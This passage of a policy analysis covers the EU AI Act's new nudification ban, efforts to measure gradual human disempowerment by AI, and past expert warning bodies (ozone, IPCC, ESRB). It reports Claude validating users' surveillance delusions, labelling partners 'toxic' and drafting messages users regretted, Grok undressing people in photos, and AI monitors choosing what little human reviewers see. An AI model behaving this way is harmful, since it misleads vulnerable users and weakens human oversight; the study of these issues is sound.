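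Parliament has since claimed more of the credit. In a European Parliament press release in June, an MEP was proud that "this Parliament fought for the ban". Parliament did support it, adopting a position that included the ban by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The order of the drafts doesn't prove who had the idea, since the groups in Parliament that wanted a ban may have influenced governments too.

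Public anger probably explains why the subject moved so quickly over the winter. In January 2026, between the Commission's proposal and the Council's draft, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, caused an international outcry by undressing women and children in photographs at users' request. Lawmakers don't mention Grok in the regulation, but they write that the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images, had created an "urgent need" for a ban. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban "something that our citizens expect" in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

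Expert evidence is a much weaker explanation. In their reasons for the ban, the European Parliament and Council mention the duty to keep Article 5 under review but no findings from the Commission's review. When they drafted their positions, that review had not been published and the scientific panel did not exist, so they could not have cited either.

The Commission already had relevant evidence when it proposed the omnibus. Its incident data ran to May 2025, and respondents had complained about AI-generated nude images by July. The omnibus, proposed four months later, didn't include a ban. Perhaps the Commission's staff hadn't finished the analysis, or the Commission didn't want to add restrictions to a package meant to simplify the law. Once politicians took up the subject, the Commission hinted that the omnibus could be a good moment to act, according to Digital Watch. The analysis may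 have made the Commission more willing to accept the ban, but it didn't lead it to propose one.

Legislation, normally the slowest route, took only about four months from the Council's draft ban to the signing of the law on 8 July. That is within the time that Parliament and the Council can spend considering a delegated act. Lawmakers already had a bill in progress, and they had a firm deadline because they wanted to postpone the high-risk rules before those rules took effect on 2 August. A ban that needed its own proposal would have taken longer. Counted from the end of the Commission's incident data, the response took a little over 13 months.

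The subject also helped, because the harm was obvious and few politicians would want to defend the apps. A proposal to restrict AI companions would face objections from the companies that sell them and from many people who like using them.

### What the new ban covers

The regulation adds two provisions to Article 5, one covering realistic intimate or sexually explicit material showing an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented, and one covering child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts the change as one ban in its overview.

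Companies may not sell a system intended to make such material, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without major technical changes. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. In the review, the Commission had described the gap as covering any system "intended or capable of" making sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers drew the ban more narrowly because almost any powerful image generator might be capable of making them.

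The ban on using a system for this purpose applies to deployers, which under the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who makes such an image of a classmate would therefore have to be dealt with under criminal law. The ban also doesn't cover cartoonish images or edits that don't expose more of a person's body or change the sexual activity shown.

Lawmakers have closed most of the legal gap, but the apps haven't disappeared. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The ban had applied for only one day, which is too short to judge it. Companies are also waiting for guidelines, and the Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella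 bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Guidelines are the quickest way to change the Act's effect, but here they have fallen behind legislative amendment, the slowest way.

### The second review

The omnibus amended the articles on either side of Article 112 but not Article 112 itself, so the Commission still has to assess the lists every year. The Commission wrote in May that the next assessment was due in 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published one by early December. A late review would have no automatic consequence, because Article 112 sets no exact date for the yearly findings and no penalty for delay.

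The next review could draw on better material. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August, and the scientific panel has begun defining its work on manipulation and socio-technical risks. Uuk reports that in November the AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. All of this would count as evidence under Article 112 if the Commission chose to use it.

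Whether a review can use the panel's work depends partly on when the Commission stops collecting evidence. The first review came out ten months after the consultation ended. With the same delay, a review published in December 2026 would use evidence only up to February 2026, more than three months before the panel existed.

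## Whether experts can detect gradual disempowerment

The Commission can weigh evidence of gradual disempowerment in its yearly review only if somebody has collected it. Nobody directly measures how much influence people have over the economy or the state. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) states that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. Researchers have to rely on changes that would probably accompany a loss of influence but could also have other causes.

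### Signs and their other explanations

| Possible sign | Who measures it | How often | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | National statistical offices | Quarterly or yearly | Recessions, rents, trade, weaker unions |
| Decisions handed to AI | AI companies, about themselves | Irregularly | New definitions, or people delegating routine work to concentrate on what matters |
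| Individual reliance on AI | Academics and AI companies | Mostly in one-off studies | Tighter deadlines, better tools, more willingness to admit use |
| Concentration of control over AI | Academic researchers | Yearly for some statistics | High training costs, mergers, changes in which models researchers count |

The figures on workers' share of income are the most reliable, because statistical offices have collected them for decades. They are also relevant to the theory that governments care less about workers once they no longer need to tax wages. But the share changes for many reasons. In a recession, profits usually fall faster than wages, so the workers' share can rise while people are losing their jobs. The share also depends on how statisticians divide a self-employed plumber's income between pay and profit. And income is only a rough guide to influence, since pensioners earn no wages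 but politicians in most democracies are wary of upsetting them.

Concentration of control is harder to define. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose combining several measures of how much power different groups have to shape AI, so that policymakers could follow changes over time. They base the idea on Stanford University's AI Index, which compiles statistics about the field. A power index could show that five companies had gained control over most AI, but not whether the people running those companies were still making the decisions, which matters if the worry is that people in general are losing influence.

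*The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture the shift to an economy in which AI agents do much of the work, because investment, adoption by firms, robots, electricity use and jobs are each measured in different statistics. That seems right, but watching more indicators makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

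### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The most direct evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the paper that introduced the concept of gradual disempowerment.

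The study concerns "situational" disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask a chatbot to write an objection to clearing it, then send the objection even though it doesn't express their view. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly valued, so they mostly rated the potential for such harm, on a scale from none to severe.

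| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

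In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence services were following them, declared their partners "toxic", or wrote complete messages for them to send. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message. Most of those who had adopted a distorted belief showed no regret, so a survey asking people whether AI had misled them would have missed these users.

The rates are per conversation, so the share of people affected could be very different. If severe cases occurred at random, a person who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 53% chance of at least one that year (1 − 0.99924¹⁰⁰⁰). If a small group of vulnerable users accounted for nearly all of them, most people would never have one. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell which is closer to the truth.

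They also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain this, because the rates rose within those topics too. But the people leaving ratings may have changed. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 700 about failed coding tasks and 30 about disempowering conversations, a share of 3%. If the model improves and the ratings about failed tasks drop to 200, the total falls to 500 and the same 30 conversations make up 6% of it, even though nobody has become more dependent.

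Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its model on such ratings might make the model more disempowering. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, choosing the answers that the preference model rated highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. Ordinary training thus seems to do little to prevent the problem, though the test doesn't suggest that it makes the problem much worse.

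The study's other weaknesses are that it covers one company's users and that a Claude model did the classifying. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale because it treats "severe" and "moderate" as close. Sharma and colleagues present the results as a broad picture of behaviour and warn against treating them as precise rates.

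Its connection to gradual disempowerment is also loose. A bank clerk who loses a job to software may understand exactly what has happened and act on their own values throughout, so the study's definition wouldn't count them as disempowered. The researchers accept that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without the kind of disempowerment they measured, but suggest that competition could link the two. If people working with AI outperform people working alone, but their work reflects their own values less, a growing share of economic and cultural output would drift away from what people want.

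### Reliance and lost skills

People can rely on a tool without losing anything important. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. To detect harmful reliance, researchers need to find out what people can still do without AI.

Randomised trials are the best way to establish that AI weakens people's skills, because chance decides who gets the help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of such trials and offers the results as evidence for gradual disempowerment at the level of individual thinking. The finding agrees with the school experiment in Türkiye that the UN panel cites, where students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost it. But these trials can't establish that millions of people with weaker skills would lose their influence over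 a government.

Surveys cover more people but leave the cause unclear. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews this research and finds that heavier AI use goes with weaker critical thinking in surveys taken at one point in time, but cautions that this doesn't establish a decline in skill. People who dislike careful thinking may use AI more. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that most studies ask about intentions or self-reported use and don't observe people making consequential decisions. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated their dependence with habitual use, handing over tasks, and a feeling that their own abilities were fading. Their accounts could help researchers write better survey questions, but they don't measure whether those abilities declined.

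*Offloading Score* (2026) estimates how much mental effort a person hands to an AI tool by comparing their work with how they would have done it without the tool. In a test with 40 experienced freelance programmers, those with one hour for a task relied on AI significantly more than those with four hours. A rise in the score across a whole profession could therefore be misleading, since the cause might be managers setting shorter deadlines.

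*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) comes closest to defining disempowerment mathematically. Its index is the value a person could originally have secured without the AI adviser, minus the value they can expect after relying on it, both judged by their original goals. Someone who could have reached 10 alone and now gets 12 with advice has an index of −2, so the adviser has helped. If they later get only 7, the index is 3, and they are worse off than they would have been alone. Nobody can observe what the same person would have achieved alone, so researchers would have to estimate it from a comparison group. The model also leaves out advice that changes what people want, which may matter most in politics.

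### Who actually decides

The best figures on decisions handed to AI come from the companies that build it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, collects what those companies disclose about their own research. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

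People review only a tiny part of what the agents do. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of those. The agents must therefore produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people read no more than one in a million. This doesn't prove that people have lost control, since an auditor can check a company's accounts by reading a small sample. But the auditor chooses that sample, while AI systems choose most of what Anthropic's reviewers see.

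The companies have a strong incentive to remove people from the process. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, a session would take a fifth as long. Pistillo and colleagues want a government task force to set a minimum reporting standard, because each company now publishes its own measures on its own schedule. The standard would give experts regular data on delegation, though only for some of the least typical workplaces in the economy.

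Experts know much less about ordinary employers. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms every year whether they use AI, but the answers don't show who makes the decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies an older distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A manager who signs off one of three options selected by software keeps formal authority but may have lost much of the real authority.

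Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring gradual disempowerment by looking at decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree, and at how small those groups can be and whom they contain. On a five-person loan committee that decides by majority, any three members can settle a case, which gives ten possible winning trios, all human. If the bank replaces two members with AI systems, there are still ten trios, but only one is all human. The committee's size and voting rule haven't changed, but the people on it now need an AI's vote unless all three of them agree.

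Agenda control, in which AI shapes which options people consider, is harder to detect. If software picks the loan applications that reach an all-human committee, a count of the committee's votes would show no change. Moon and Boudreaux list agenda control as one of three routes to a loss of human agency, along with fewer people taking part in decisions and AI gaining a share in them. An outside expert would need to examine how an office works before relying on its organisation chart.

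One test is to give people AI decisions that they ought to reject and count how many they approve. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests this as a way to catch rubber-stamping, and notes that figures on AI adoption can't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. Suppose a benefits office mixes 100 wrong refusals into its staff's ordinary caseload every year. If staff catch 80 of them in the first year and 45 three years later, they have lost some practical control over the results, even though an official still signs every letter. A rising workload could also explain the drop. A reader of the essay replied that such tests mainly cover the failures their designers expect, and miss officials who notice a mistake but have reasons to leave it alone.

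Experts could detect several parts of gradual disempowerment with existing methods, but they lack regular data and a tested link between those parts and a loss of influence over society. The premise that signs appear early enough is therefore plausible for particular offices and professions, but still mostly a hope for a whole country.

### A trial alert

An invented example can show whether an expert body could report a well-documented decline. In it, the EU panel has much better data than is now available. Surveys in every member state in 2029 find that 31% of adults made a major financial, medical or legal decision in the past year mainly on a chatbot's advice, up from 12% in 2026. Company A's Model M provides 45% of that advice.

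The panel would have to fit its warning into the fields that Article 90 requires, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu:

| Field | What the panel could write | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | A concrete identifiable risk at Union level | The trend covers the whole EU, but depending on advice isn't in itself an injury |
| Provider's point of contact | Company A's compliance office | More than half of the advice comes from other companies |
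| Relevant facts | The rise from 12% to 31%. In trials, half of users followed advice that contained an obvious mistake | The facts describe the users more than the model |
| Reasons for the alert | People may lose the ability to judge advice, and one error in Model M could mislead millions | The loss of ability is a forecast, and an error in any popular service could mislead millions |
| Other information (optional) | A suggestion that the AI Office test whether Model M discourages users from checking its advice | Very little, but the panel has no evidence yet that it does |

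The requirement to name a provider is the biggest problem. If the Commission removed Model M from the market, most of its users would probably switch to another chatbot within a week, and the 31% would hardly change. Company A could reasonably object that the panel had singled it out for a habit that its competitors' customers share. A separate alert for each provider would be fairer, but each alert would still blame one company for a trend that none of them could stop alone.

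The words "concrete identifiable risk" are more flexible. The panel could describe a specific accident, such as Model M giving the wrong deadline for a new tax and millions of people missing it. That risk is concrete, but it concerns errors. An alert based on it would lapse if Company A made Model M's advice more accurate, and greater accuracy would probably make people depend on the model more.

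Lawmakers expected alerts to lead to follow-ups such as investigations, according to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the AI Act's explanatory text. Investigators might find that Company A's model works as advertised and that its users are pleased with it. The AI Office would then have no breach to pursue.

### A narrower alert

The best way to address these difficulties is to write the alert about something Model M does to its users. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every company signing the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models must assess, along with cyber offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. These companies must also look for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so the panel isn't necessarily limited to those four.

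Suppose Company A trains Model M on user ratings, and after an update the model more often tells people that they don't need a doctor or a lawyer. The panel could then identify a specific model, the change in it and the people at risk. Testers could ask the old and new versions the same questions, and the company could reverse the update. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts so that others could compare chatbots, and the AI Office could ask Company A to run them.

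The panel is reasonably well placed to prepare such a case. The European Commission lists harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks among the panel's initial areas of work. Socio-technical risks arise from the way people and technology affect each other. If the panel defines that work broadly enough to include dependence, it could develop tests before a crisis makes them urgent.

A narrower alert covers only the dependence that a company's design causes, not dependence among people who use a chatbot because its advice is good and a lawyer charges €200 an hour. To raise those cases, the panel would do better to send the AI Office an ordinary opinion, which doesn't have to name a provider. The panel's tasks include advising on the impacts of general-purpose models, and its secretariat normally has to publish the panel's opinions.

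Access to data is also a problem because companies hold the records of what people ask chatbots. Anthropic could study 1.5 million conversations because they took place on its own service. The UN panel's mandate is wide enough to cover gradual disempowerment, but the panel can't demand those records. The EU panel can request them through the AI Office, but its strongest instrument has to concern a model. Neither panel has both the mandate and the access that the argument's second premise requires.

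### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

Governments need evidence to make good rules, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may act too late to prevent harm. The UN panel described this evidence dilemma as a central challenge when it released its first report.

The case for acting early depends on the possibility that a loss of influence could be permanent. An unnecessary rule can cause harm, but a parliament that still answers to its voters can repeal it. Moon and Boudreaux describe theories in which, past some threshold, people no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing to regain control of decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in control may go undetected until people have already given up authority.

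Permanence makes the loss from acting too late larger, so a less certain warning can justify acting early. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *L* the loss from acting too late and *C* the harm from a needless rule. Acting early is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). That threshold is 10% if *L* is nine times *C*, and 1% if *L* is 99 times *C*. The calculation assumes that the early rule would prevent the loss, a strong assumption about a process that nobody can yet measure. With a large enough *L*, it would also justify restrictions against almost any imaginable catastrophe.

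Another reason not to wait is that emergencies may draw attention away from gradual changes. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo imagines governments that keep turning to emergencies while people's economic role shrinks. The paper describes a scenario set around 2049, so it provides no evidence that this will happen, but expert bodies' work in 2026 fits the pattern fairly well. The UN panel wrote its first thematic brief about a hacking incident, and so far no expert body has published one about people's gradual loss of influence.

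The strongest argument for waiting is that a mistaken rule would hurt people. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may get useful advice from a chatbot, and a rule meant to protect that tenant's independence could leave them with no advice. Lawmakers can't tell from present evidence which kinds of reliance to discourage. If they guess, they may restrict the helpful kind, and companies will spend years building products around the wrong rule. Experts who cause such a mistake will also find it harder to get lawmakers to listen the next time.

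For similar reasons, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises against letting indicators of AI progress trigger a response automatically. It says they are useful for keeping assessment regular and giving people a shared vocabulary. That advice suits disempowerment for now, since nobody knows what value of any indicator would be dangerous.

The dilemma is much less severe for measurement than for bans. A yearly survey of reliance on AI costs little, and a government can cancel it if the results are uninteresting. Delaying the survey would do more harm than it seems, because nobody in 2036 will be able to test how well officials supervised their software in 2026. Baseline data would be useful whichever side turns out to be right.

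### Doubts about the harm itself

Some critics doubt that people would give up influence quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička argues that gradual disempowerment scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as people organising, striking, forming parties and refusing to use products. He points to many historical examples of societies shaping a technology as they adopted it, and he expects serious conflict over AI well before anyone loses all influence.

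If Jedlička is right, warnings affect what they predict. He uses the example of a bank run, in which customers' fear that a sound bank will fail is enough to make it fail. A warning about AI could instead prevent what it predicts. If enough people believed they were about to lose their influence, they might keep it by voting for limits or insisting on human staff. Observers might then conclude that the experts had been wrong.

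The theory's supporters can reasonably answer that resistance requires bargaining power. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI reduces that need, so protest could be effective in 2027 but much less so later. Jedlička's objection makes the outcome less certain, but it also gives experts a reason to warn people while protest still works.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the theory's assumption that institutions are reasonably responsive to people today. If they aren't, the forces that are supposed to correct them may already be weak. A low level of human influence in 2030 would therefore prove little without a measurement from before AI spread. Critics can also question whether the harm is distinct. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI companies, that is a familiar kind of inequality, and governments already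 have taxes and competition law to address it. A loss of influence that eventually reached the owners too would be new, but there is little evidence of that so far.

Permanence may be the best way to distinguish a serious loss of control from a convenience. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people often delegate decisions while remaining able to change the arrangement, and says the existential concern begins when they permanently lose that ability. Experts could measure how close an institution is to that point. For example, a tax office could try once a year to process a week's cases without AI and record how many it completed. If the number fell every year, the experts could report a trend that officials would understand. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

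### When several bodies agree

Experts can say publicly that dependence is growing without settling these questions. In their joint statement of 16 November 2026, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group wrote that individuals, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (Humana, 2026) reports that the Commission called a joint statement by the two groups an unusual step.

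Humana's title raises the question of whose agency the advisers mean, and the same question applies to the dependence they describe. The advisers recommend that Europe reduce its strategic dependencies and build the capacity to evaluate AI independently of foreign companies. Replacing American models with European ones would achieve much of that, but an official who had stopped thinking about individual cases would be as dependent on a French model as on an American one. The advisers' call for stronger human oversight addresses dependence more generally. But the statement's abstract gives no measure of dependence, so it is better evidence of what senior advisers believe than of how far the process has gone.

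Several expert bodies have now expressed related concerns, which should persuade a minister more if the bodies reached their views separately. Suppose a body is four times as likely to issue a warning if a danger is real as if it isn't, and the minister initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is real. One warning should raise this to 50%, and a second, fully independent warning should raise it to 80%. If the second body only repeats the first, the minister should stay at 50%.

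Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU panel. On the EU panel he has one vote out of 60, so he couldn't get an alert adopted without persuading 30 colleagues. He has more influence as a chair of the other two, where he can help shape which subjects they study and how they present them. Serving on all three also has an advantage, since he can tell the EU panel months before a report comes out what the UN panel has learned.

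Shared evidence probably matters more than shared members. The UN panel reported results from the British institute's persuasion study, so a government that treated the two bodies' concerns about persuasion as separate findings would count the same experiments twice. Research on disempowerment calls for the same caution, because two of the people who developed the theory also supervised the largest measurement and helped write it up. They may well be the best people for the job, but a team of sceptics using another company's data would provide a stronger check.

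Ministers should give more weight to agreement between different kinds of data than to the number of panels that have signed a warning. If a statistical office's survey, a company's conversation records and a test of officials' judgement all showed growing dependence on AI, a single mistake would be unlikely to explain all three results.

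## What happened when expert bodies warned in other fields

The argument for expert bodies also depends on their warnings reaching someone who can change the rules, and on that person acting in time. A minister can believe a warning and still do nothing. The AI bodies are too new to have much of a record on either point. Older bodies have warned governments about the ozone layer, the climate, financial crises and epidemics, with widely varying results.

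### From an ozone finding to a binding rule

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members must review those limits at least every four years and convene expert panels at least a year before each review. If the findings call for tighter limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, members can adopt an "adjustment". Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, they get at least six months' notice of a proposed adjustment and must try to reach consensus before deciding by a two-thirds majority. An adjustment binds every member and normally takes effect six months after official notice of the decision, according to the treaty extract in University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. National parliaments don't have to ratify it.

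Members used this procedure in 2007 for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. HCFCs do less damage than the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) they replaced. The treaty had covered them since 1992, but rich countries could keep using them until 2030 and developing countries until 2040. Members had asked the treaty's technology and economics panel about the benefits of phasing them out earlier. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) lists the panel's reply among the papers for the 2007 meeting.

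The meeting opened in Montreal on 17 September 2007. The scientific panel named one HCFC among the main causes of current ozone loss, and the technology panel recommended a faster phase-out, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). Nine countries had submitted six proposals for speeding up the phase-out.

The technology panel hadn't assessed how cost-effective the alternatives were, which left the question of cost largely open. China and Kuwait objected that alternative technologies were lacking, while the European Commission thought they existed for most uses. Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between the new timetable and the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. Negotiators reached a compromise on Friday evening, and the meeting adopted it that night.

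UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* brought rich countries' phase-out forward to 2020, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013 at their average for 2009 and 2010, then reduce it in steps. A country that averaged 1,000 tonnes could use 900 tonnes in 2015, 650 in 2020 and 325 in 2025. From 2030 to 2040 it could use an average of 25 tonnes a year for servicing. In return, the decision promised enough money to cover all agreed extra costs. The industry body EFCTC expected the adjustment to take effect before June 2008, within about nine months of the meeting.

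Amendments to the treaty, which do need ratification, take much longer to bind every member. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 added other controls on HCFCs, and eight years later 59 of the treaty's 191 members still hadn't ratified it. The adjustment procedure therefore best explains how the 2007 decision could bind everyone so quickly, although members might not have agreed to that decision without substitutes and the fund.

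The procedure covers only chemicals already on the list. At the same meeting, the EU proposed action on some newer ozone-depleting substances but dropped the idea after the United States replied that they posed no significant threat. Greenpeace warned that companies might replace HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), many of which strongly warm the climate. Governments added HFCs to the treaty nine years later, which required an amendment. Similarly, the European Commission can add high-risk uses to the AI Act only within the eight areas named in the law.

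Scientists first raised concerns about the ozone layer in the early 1970s, about 15 years before governments agreed on a treaty with binding limits.

### What the climate reports changed

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has no comparable procedure for turning its findings into rules. Two UN bodies created it in 1988, and it published six full assessments between 1990 and 2023. Governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line, but doing so doesn't commit them to any limit on emissions.

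The reports have still had considerable influence. *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025) credits the first with a decisive role in creating the UN's climate convention of 1992 and the fifth with triggering the Paris Agreement of 2015. The reports also made it much harder to deny that people are warming the planet.

The IPCC helped establish the idea of a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. At 40 billion tonnes of emissions a year, a remaining budget of 400 billion tonnes would run out in ten years, and each year of delay would use up some of what is left. Earlier discussions had often treated the problem as one of holding emissions at a stable level, which made delay look fairly harmless.

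The IPCC's reports didn't stop emissions from rising. Warming accelerated during the panel's first 35 years, and some scientists have called for an end to its work because governments do too little in response. Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine contributors to the reports, but most were based in Europe and the group can't speak for the whole panel. Some interviewees thought the findings clearly showed what governments should do, but felt unable to say so because the reports have to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". The UN's AI panel works under almost the same rule.

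The IPCC's reports may also understate the danger. They summarise the results of many climate models and leave out the most extreme ones. According to the interviewees, individual models had included recent changes that the combined projections missed. Scientists can defend a cautious estimate more easily, but it gives governments less reason to prepare for an unlikely disaster.

Many of the governments that have responded slowly to climate warnings did act on ozone, but that required smaller changes. A refrigerator still keeps food cold with a new gas in it, while cutting carbon dioxide means changing how countries produce power, move goods and heat homes. If the climate convention had allowed two-thirds of its members to impose binding cuts on the rest, some of the largest emitters would probably have stayed out. The lack of a decision procedure explains why governments can receive a report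 without having to make a decision, but the difficulty of cutting emissions better explains why they haven't chosen to do more.

*The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that the IPCC will struggle to judge past climate policy, partly because governments approve its reports and partly because its earlier reports championed models that forecast cheap and easy policies. An AI panel that needed governments' approval could also find it harder to report that a rule wasn't working.

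### Doubts about a climate panel for AI

Several researchers have warned against copying the IPCC for AI, most often because it is slow. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* calls time the biggest challenge and estimates that the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that an assessment usually takes five to seven years. At that pace, an assessment that began when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would be due between late 2027 and late 2029. United Nations University (2025) also concludes that AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels provide.

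Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that the IPCC's need for consensus leaves it exposed to political pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. They expected an AI body to face similar pressure, since AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. But they liked the IPCC's practice of having independent groups each estimate the risks and a central body compare the results.

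Pouget and colleagues, who include the EU panel's current chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, add that AI's effects are harder to measure than climate change and more entangled in national rivalries. Even so, they wanted the UN to involve governments closely in a broad, slow report, because governments are more likely to accept findings they have helped to write. They also wanted a separate group of independent scientists to assess the most advanced AI every year, because they thought no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to everyone. The UN's AI panel reports yearly, which puts more weight on speed.

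The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could revise and approve the annual report by a two-thirds vote and record dissent in footnotes. No single member could then block the report. But the dissenters might include the countries where most leading AI companies are based, and their cooperation would matter more than the size of the majority.

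The IPCC also has defenders in AI research. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) draws practical lessons from the IPCC's history and proposes that NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, organise a similar effort, because the international AI summits lack the conference's standing among scientists. This could improve the evidence behind a warning, but a research conference would have even less influence over governments than the IPCC has.

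### Act or explain in European finance

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can require an answer to its advice, but it can't force anyone to follow it. The EU created the board after the global financial crisis to look for dangers to the whole financial system, and it began work in January 2011. Its members are mainly central banks and financial supervisors. They can decide by majority, so no country can block a warning about itself.

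The board issues a warning when it finds a significant risk and a recommendation when it wants someone to act on one. Anyone who receives a recommendation must report what they have done or justify doing nothing. This rule, known as "act or explain", doesn't apply to warnings.

By December 2024 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) had issued four warnings and 30 recommendations on its own initiative, according to its report *Building on a decade of success* (2024). In three of the warnings, issued in 2016, 2019 and 2021, the board told a total of 18 countries that their housing markets had become vulnerable. All 18 tightened their rules, mostly by making banks hold more capital or by limiting what households could borrow. The board later judged the response sufficient in eight countries and insufficient in the other ten. By the time of the report, it had sent recommendations to eight of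 those ten.

The published results for recommendations look excellent. Across the 24 recommendations the board had assessed, recipients fully complied in 61% of cases, largely complied in 16% and partially complied in 3%. In the remaining 20%, they took no action but gave reasons that the board accepted. The board found only one case of non-compliance.

These figures come from the board itself, and they are weaker evidence of action than they appear. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) grades 31 authorities on a recommendation about sharing information on branches of foreign banks. It rates 28 of them fully compliant and accepts the reasons the other three gave for not acting. But over four years, the assessors found only two cases of authorities exchanging the kind of information the board had in mind.

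The grades are high partly because the scoring method gives an accepted excuse the same score as full compliance. For example, the board had asked the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, to issue guidelines and to monitor the exchanges. The agency issued no guidelines but explained why, and it scored 1 on that part, which was worth 70% of the grade. It scored 0.75 on the monitoring, which was worth 30%. Its total was 0.925 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75), and the board counts a score of 0.90 or above as "fully compliant".

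The process was also slow and lenient. The board made the recommendation in September 2019 but didn't publish the final grades until January 2026. When the assessment began, six of the 31 authorities, the Commission and the banking agency hadn't submitted their reports. Authorities with low provisional grades could send further explanations, and in every case their grades went up. The assessors come from national authorities, although they generally don't grade their own country.

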